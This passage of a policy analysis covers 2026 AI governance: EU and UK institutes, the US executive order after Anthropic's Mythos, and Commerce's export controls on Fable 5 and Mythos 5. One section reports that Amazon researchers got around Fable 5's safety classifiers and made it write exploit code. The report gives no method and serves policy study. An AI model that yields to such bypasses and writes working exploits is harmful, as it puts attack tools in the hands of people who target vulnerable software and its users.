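The EU is weaker than its staff figures suggest. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the AI Office, from promoting innovation to enforcing the Act, whereas the British institute works only on advanced AI. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament after Mythos that just over 40 of the office's staff worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July 2026, days before the office's enforcement powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The extra 38 people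 arrived only as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

Hiring rules explain part of the difference. The Commission accepts only EU citizens, takes months to make each appointment and cannot pay much above its fixed scales. Transformer found that at least two AI Office employees had moved to the British institute in 2025. The office did not fill the post of lead scientific adviser until 2026, though applications had closed in December 2024.

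### Did the voluntary bodies do better?

Defenders of the voluntary approach have a strong case on speed. Britain had a funded taskforce five months after ChatGPT appeared and was testing models by the end of 2023. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in the EU's office in December 2024, of whom some 30 worked on the AI Act. Voss wanted more than 200.

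The voluntary approach also did better on access to Mythos. The British institute studied the model early, while Virkkunen was still explaining that requests for model access would become mandatory in August. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the EU could not yet require it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that, in their safety testing documents for 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities.

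The American case weakens the argument that the British institute succeeded because it had no legal powers. CAISI was just as voluntary, and the same company documents do not credit it with any findings. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, even after a government loan raised the American figure to about $15 million for 2026. The administration also sidelined CAISI in the spring 2026 quarrel over Mythos. Britain's success probably owes more to money, hiring and support from ministers. Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so the institute's findings reach the top of government without any statute.

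Voluntary access also depends on what the developer gains from it. An independent test suited Anthropic because it made the announcement of Mythos more credible. A company that expected an embarrassing result, or was hurrying to beat a competitor, would have less reason to share its model. The British institute cannot make a company share its model or delay a release if its tests go badly.

Legal powers may also lead companies to cooperate before regulators use them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, companies were giving the AI Office information and discussing technical matters with it during the year before enforcement. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Christoph notes that companies that sign can expect more trust from the Commission, while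 those that refuse, such as Meta, can expect more questions. It is hard to know how many would have signed the code if no law had backed it.

The Commission says it still prefers discussion and will use formal powers where discussion is not enough. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also suggests a gradual start. It opened cases against several large platforms within months but fined none of them in the first year.

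*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's incidents. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. The signatories added that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, including how much computing power they used, and that the EU needs people who can check these declarations. The same concern applies to any office with more authority than staff.

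## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

Britain responded to Claude Mythos with the institutions it already had. The United States also had a testing office, the Commerce Department's CAISI, which had early access to new models through agreements with developers. But American officials spent eight weeks disputing who should test models like Mythos. The executive order that followed gave the leading roles to the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury, and only an advisory role to Commerce.

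### What Anthropic demonstrated

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance and had written many working exploits. One flaw had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

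Outsiders could check only part of Anthropic's claim in April. Anthropic published details of some flaws that software makers had already repaired. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from its description of the flaw that lets anyone confirm later that the description already existed. Withholding the full descriptions was sensible because they would have helped attackers, but officials had to take much of the claim on trust.

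Epoch AI published its review of the public evidence on 11 June, nine days after the president signed the order. It treats finding flaws and turning them into attacks as separate skills. The evidence for a jump in developing attacks is strong. On Epoch's combined index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead, although many people had thought the two models were equal. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos, and several of the older tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

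The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic's free credits funded a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

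The demonstration therefore showed a real advance in a dangerous skill, though a narrower one than the announcement suggested. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to have similar systems within months and freely downloadable Chinese models to follow a year or so later (Fortune, 2026). If he was right, restricting one company's model would only delay wider access to these skills. The British AI Security Institute had already cut its estimate of the time AI hacking skills took to double from eight months to 4.7. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, it was unclear whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 marked a faster trend or a single jump.

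### The quarrel with the Pentagon

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited their use in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

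The White House considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems altogether. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026) that regulating by contract gives great power to whichever agency negotiates, because the contract's terms can become the whole administration's policy.

Agencies wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and a ban would have prevented that. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with other departments, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by the end of the month the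 White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label.

The Pentagon was still expelling Anthropic's software months after other parts of the government had sought access to the company's strongest model. In a mid-July letter, which the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August, the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business.

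### The Treasury raises the alarm

The Treasury had played little part in AI policy before Mythos, but it is responsible for the security of the financial sector. Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

Bessent had also joined a call that Vice-President JD Vance held in April with the heads of the leading AI companies. Horizon places the call in the run-up to the model's release. Vance warned that new models could be used to attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not defend. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes this call as the start of the administration's response. The White House put the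 national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, in charge. Officials also asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more organisations. No law obliged the company to agree, but even before the government had written any rules, the request gave it some influence over who could use the model.

Cairncross's control over access frustrated other officials who wanted a say. Bessent was already complaining about the pace of the response, and Cairncross came to believe the Treasury was too involved.

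### The testing agreements and the rival plan

On 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI plan, Axios reported at the time. A few days later, staff took the announcement off the website of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, without being told why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

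The administration also contradicted itself in public. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that future models might go through a process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, quickly played this down, and Hassett later denied that anybody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy".

Meanwhile, Cairncross's office proposed a large testing centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. Supporters could cite the agencies' experience with hacking and secret information. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the *Washington Post*, described an administration sharply split over the plan.

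Commerce officials answered that CAISI already had a working evaluation system and staff with advanced degrees in AI. They also argued that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spy agencies and that other countries would see the tests as weaponised, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. These were serious objections because all of CAISI's access depended on companies' consent. But intelligence agencies could reply that a compulsory scheme would not need goodwill, and some of their officials wanted testing to be mandatory, according to *Post* reporting reproduced in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026).

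Supporters of mandatory vetting lost the argument before the president saw a final text. Officials had considered requiring early access to new models or making a review a condition of government contracts. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, the remaining draft offered only voluntary vetting, although a poll had found that 82 per cent of voters favoured required access.

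### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that several chief executives had been unable to attend.

Politico reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft order, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Brennan Center, citing media reports, writes that Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. The president signed the version with the 30-day period on 2 June.

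### The order, clause by clause

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 opens with a promise not to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", followed by an acknowledgment that advanced AI raises new national security questions. The remaining clauses mostly assign tasks.

| Section | Who leads | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Strengthen the cyber defence of the government's national security systems | 30 days |
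| 2(b) | Defense Department | Do the same for its own systems | 30 days |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue directives to civilian agencies, expand AI-based defences, and help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get tools | 30 days |
| 2(d) | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | 30 days |
| 2(e) | Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days |
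| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of security specialists | 60 days |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create a classified test of cyber capabilities and set a threshold | 60 days |
| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Design a voluntary scheme for access before release | 60 days |
| 4 | Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting hackers who use AI | None |

CISA's directives under section 2(c) bind only civilian federal agencies. The same clause calls for CISA to help outside organisations obtain security tools, including, "where appropriate", the most powerful models.

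The Treasury's clearinghouse under section 2(d) is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. This work takes the Treasury well beyond finance, because the same flaw can affect a bank and a water plant. Companies take part by choice. The Treasury has to consult the cyber director, the NSA and CISA, which have the technical skills it lacks.

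Section 3(a) matters most for jurisdiction. Any model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves the agencies to define. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the test together, and then the NSA's director makes "such a determination". Because that phrase directly follows the words about setting the threshold, it most naturally gives the director control of the threshold. Two outside readings also put the NSA in charge. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), treats the director as having the final decision, and the Office of Senator Budd reads the clause as also letting the director decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

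Commerce appears once, among the officials the three lead agencies must consult on all of section 3. It is not among those the NSA's director must consult before deciding. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports another small change, which is that the signed order has the Commerce secretary take part "through the Director of" NIST, words that were not in the May draft. The addition gave Commerce's role to its standards agency, and the order does not name CAISI.

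Besides the 30 days of government access, section 3(b) lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive it early. The government gets access before those partners, so its access could begin well before public release. If the scheme had existed at the time of Mythos, the government's access would have begun before 7 April, because many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then.

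The shelved draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The British AI Security Institute saw a newer version of Mythos beat the model's earlier scores within about a month, so a long wait can put a developer behind rivals that release models every few weeks. But 30 days may be too short to find a dangerous ability and repair the systems it threatens. The order does not specify what happens if the government has not finished or disagrees with the developer. The scheme is voluntary, so the developer can apparently go ahead, though the Brennan Center expects companies to fear retaliation if they do.

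Section 3(c) of the order, the disclaimer about mandatory licences, leaves agencies' powers under other laws untouched, so it is narrower than the ban on such licences that Defense One describes. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

Section 5 limits agencies to existing law and funding and prevents outside parties from suing to enforce the order. So although section 3(b) calls for confidentiality, a company that hands over its most valuable model has to rely on a separate agreement for protection. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

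### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. Under the memorandum, national security agencies must make the most advanced models widely available to their staff while ensuring that these systems are reliable and controllable. The FBI and the intelligence director's office must also build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

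The memorandum also asks the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their models and data centres. This could include joint attack exercises, help vetting staff, and defences against rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. Horizon notes that the memorandum does not mention Commerce.

Together the two documents give the NSA several relationships with the same companies. It judges their models under the order, helps protect them under the memorandum, and is one of a group of agencies instructed to adopt the models quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health drew criticism for combining similar roles. The NSA also has an interest in using the hacking abilities of the models it assesses, since it collects intelligence by exploiting flaws in foreign systems and its director also heads the military's Cyber Command.

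### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue its internal tests. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

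Some secrecy may be reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could show criminals where to start. But CAISI's reports also covered matters that didn't need to be secret. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He cited its reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses decide whether to use those models.

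The pause outlasted the order's deadlines. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent head. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared political interference with the findings, though others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

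### Many tasks and no new money

CISA had lost a third of its staff before the order made it responsible for the directives, the help for local operators and part of the testing. It had also lacked a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tech Force, the hiring programme that the order expands, had hired only ten people by late May, Defense One reported.

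Without new money, agencies had to move staff to these tasks from other work, as the Coast Guard did after 2001. The NSA was best placed to do this because it had largely escaped deep cuts and already employed many specialists. The order therefore probably favoured the NSA even more than its text suggests.

### Did a new image choose the new venue?

Punctuated equilibrium predicts that Mythos would change AI's policy image from an industry to promote into a security threat, and that this change would bring in security agencies. Some of the evidence fits well. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that the future belonged to those who built AI rather than those who worried about it. Fourteen months later, he warned the companies about attacks on hospitals. The new test is classified, and the NSA controls its threshold.

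The older image of AI as an industry survived, however. Trump cancelled the first signing because he thought the draft would hurt an industry that was ahead of China's. In the signed order, the security image shaped the choice of agencies in section 3(a), while the industry image shaped the short review period, the voluntary terms and the disclaimer about licences.

A change of image alone also cannot explain why Commerce lost. CAISI had adopted the security image a year earlier, when the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, narrowed its list of risks. It was also working with the NSA's AI Security Center on evaluations, according to Horizon. By May 2026 both sides regarded dangerous capabilities as a security matter but disagreed about whether civilians or intelligence agencies should measure them.

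The idea of moving the work also predated Mythos. In mid-2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible places to evaluate whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Kingdon's policy window fits this better than a simple change of image, since Mythos gave people who already preferred the security agencies a chance to act.

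A simpler explanation for the NSA's role is that the agency knows more about hacking than Commerce does. This is hard to separate from the security image, which made hacking seem like the relevant expertise. But expertise doesn't explain the scope of the test in section 3, which measures only cyber capabilities, the danger Anthropic had demonstrated. According to the *Journal*, officials were already worried that advanced models could also help people make biological weapons.

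The Treasury's role is the hardest to explain by the image of AI or by expertise. The threat to banks gave Bessent a reason to get involved, but not an obvious claim to coordinate software repairs for the whole country. His personal standing probably mattered more. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* quotes a source who described him as someone businesses trusted, and Wiles was receptive to his concerns. Lutnick had fallen out of favour for going off message in interviews, but after the export-control letter he was back at the centre of AI policy, though the image of AI had not changed in those ten days. Most of this comes from anonymous officials with reasons to praise their allies, so it is better evidence that personal standing mattered than of how much influence each person had.

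The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic seems to have affected who joined the discussions more than what was decided. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, received the most important decision, whereas one would expect a White House acting on resentment to punish Anthropic or keep the Pentagon out. But because the Defense Secretary was openly hostile to the company, the White House needed other people to negotiate for access to Mythos. Bessent and Wiles did so, which gave the Treasury an early role.

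Lobbying mostly affected how strict the order was. The order's opponents won a shorter review period after access had already become voluntary. Companies had less success influencing which agency would evaluate models. OpenAI and others argued for a civilian agency and wanted a stronger CAISI, but the order gave the work to other agencies.

Wiles coordinated AI policy for only about eight months and has since left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that followed. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. In May, Cairncross had wanted to put a testing centre in the director's office. The June order did not create one, but the director now led the White House's discussions of AI.

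## Export controls on Anthropic's models and approval of new releases

Ten days after Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any mandatory licence for AI models, the Commerce Department required one for foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. Congress had passed no new law, and Commerce applied a 2018 export law in a way officials never had before, much as the Environmental Protection Agency once treated altered microbes as new chemicals.

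### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was fit for general use because it came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

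At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

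On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

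### What set it off

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to Axios, Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Bessent.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

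Anthropic objected the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

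Anthropic had an obvious interest in that test result. But Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Commerce's testers at CAISI may have been less worried than he was. Anthropic reports that CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though CAISI may have reached that view after the letter.

The Amazon report was a weak capability shock. Anthropic had already demonstrated the dangerous skill in April, and the June report concerned how well the safeguards contained it. The report probably had such a large effect because officials had spent two months worrying about Mythos.

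### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian products that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through detailed regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, so exporters can look up whether a product needs a licence.

With an *"is informed" letter*, the bureau instead privately tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Commerce has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they often precede a broader public rule.

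Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Neither fits easily. The first names particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country, allies included. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the public record supports a risk from foreign military intelligence but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. For the second, the same statute sets out a process of interagency review and public notice for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026),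 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that the bureau does not need their formal sign-off to send an "is informed" letter. Other departments thus have more say over a single licence than over the decision to require licences. Under the June order, by contrast, the NSA's director must consult several other officials before designating a model. Lutnick faced far fewer procedural requirements, which helps explain how he could act three days after the launch.

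Kessler also denied that the decision was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such evaluations.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Users send requests and get answers over the internet but never receive the model itself. Under the rule on *deemed exports*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing controlled technology.

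| What Commerce might control | Why it might count as an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | They are the technology itself | Ordinary users never receive them |
| The model's answers | Some may contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as an attack tool | Lutnick named the models, not particular answers or controlled items |
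| Access to the running model | A rival could use the answers to train a copy | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legal theory is plausible on its face. In his view, export law applies most clearly to model weights, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. He sees an arguable case for controlling dangerous answers too, but that would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. So he thinks the legal question depends partly on the disputed facts about the Amazon report.

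*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it. It also considers the best argument for Commerce, that foreign laboratories can copy a model through *distillation*, or training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. The comparison is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing source code.

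Other evidence counts against Commerce. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export law. They were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked that power. In May 2025 the administration had also given up a clearer basis for controlling weights by rescinding a Biden rule that would have put them on the control list.

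Before Bloomberg published the letter, Just Security wrote that the tool was familiar but the breadth of its use was unprecedented. It also suggested that Commerce might have used the tool because an administration that does not want general safety rules for AI may be able to use only private, one-off orders when a particular model alarms it.

No court had ruled on the question when the controls ended. Legion, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the US on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. But the department kept its reading of the law, so it could send a similar letter to another company.

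### OpenAI waits for clearance

As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

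OpenAI agreed, though no law required it to. On 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI opened a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process.

CAISI then tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and on 7 July the administration cleared it for general release. OpenAI launched it two days later. Altman told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, Fortune (2026) reports.

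The testing scheme in the June order was not ready. In the meantime, White House offices made the request, the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, ran the tests, and the company negotiated with two cabinet secretaries. CAISI had lost its public role in early June, but a major release still depended on its tests.

### A framework that nobody may read

The order required officials to design the voluntary testing scheme by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not publish the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

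On 4 August officials went through the framework with leading companies. What outsiders know of it comes mostly from anonymous sources, whose accounts Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, brings together:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The last two terms have no clear definition.
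- Developers should submit models for the 30-day review in nearly finished form.
- During that time the model stays in a secure environment that logs all access. The developer's own staff would apparently have limited use of it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

The exclusion of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, leaves a large gap. The government cannot recall a model's weights once someone has published them. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some American companies that publish their weights fear that it will lead customers to prefer closed models, which would appear to have the government's approval.

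The order classifies the cyber test and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House was not obliged to publicise the framework just because it was unclassified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release but points out that export law offers a better way to handle secrets. For decades the government published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew when the rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. She also asks what happens when the 30 days run out, how a developer can appeal, and how officials chose the roughly 100 organisations with approved early access.

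The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the government's legal reasoning (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages but had blacked out almost everything of substance, according to Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

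### The argument that this is licensing

Critics on both the left and the right argue that the government now licenses advanced AI models in all but name. The fullest version is Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning think tank. It grants that no single step creates a licensing system and rests its case on their combined effect. The argument has roughly five premises:

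1. Commerce has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model within hours.
2. Other developers know this and expect that it could happen to them.
3. They therefore treat a government request to delay a model as an instruction.
4. Officials, not the developer, decide when the delay ends.
5. The August framework turns this into a routine for future models.

If all five are true, a leading developer effectively needs a government licence to release its best model.

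The events of June establish the first premise, though a court might later have found the letter unlawful. Kessler gave good evidence for the second when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI waited for clearance for GPT-5.6, which supports the fourth. The third is an inference about motive, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including worries about misuse and the hope of shaping the rules. The fifth is the hardest to judge because outsiders cannot read the framework.

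*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a second source of pressure that does not depend on export law. The largest developers all want government contracts. An agency could start by giving bidders credit for having their models reviewed and later make the review a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with cloud computing, where a scheme for approving providers began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and later became law. Tillipman wrote before the framework was finished, so this is a forecast.

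Defenders can answer that participation is voluntary. The order disclaims licensing and cites no statute that could support a permit system. Many developers face no review at all, because their models are less advanced or their weights are public. This is a good answer to the charge that the order itself created a licensing system, but a much weaker one to the claim that the threat of an export-control letter makes the leading companies comply.

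The controls were also temporary. Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks, and OpenAI delayed its general release by about two weeks. A short restriction is much less damaging than a permanent ban, but it can still lead companies to seek approval before a release. A system that requires companies to get permission is also still licensing, however quickly officials grant it.

Another reply, which many of the critics accept, is that a president may need an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that Congress may have to grant a temporary power of this kind, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block models that independent testing found unacceptably risky. This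 reply justifies having such a power but does not show that the present arrangement is good.

For the few companies at the frontier, "licensing" describes the effect fairly well, but the word may make the arrangement sound better than it is. An ordinary licensing law specifies what applicants must show, sets a deadline for the decision and allows appeals. The day after the shutdown, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials had acted arbitrarily and after the model was already in use.

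### A shock or a quarrel with one company?

The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and Anthropic said several of them could do what had caused the alarm. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate". The ruling shows that one department had retaliated against Anthropic, but it did not cover Lutnick's decision.

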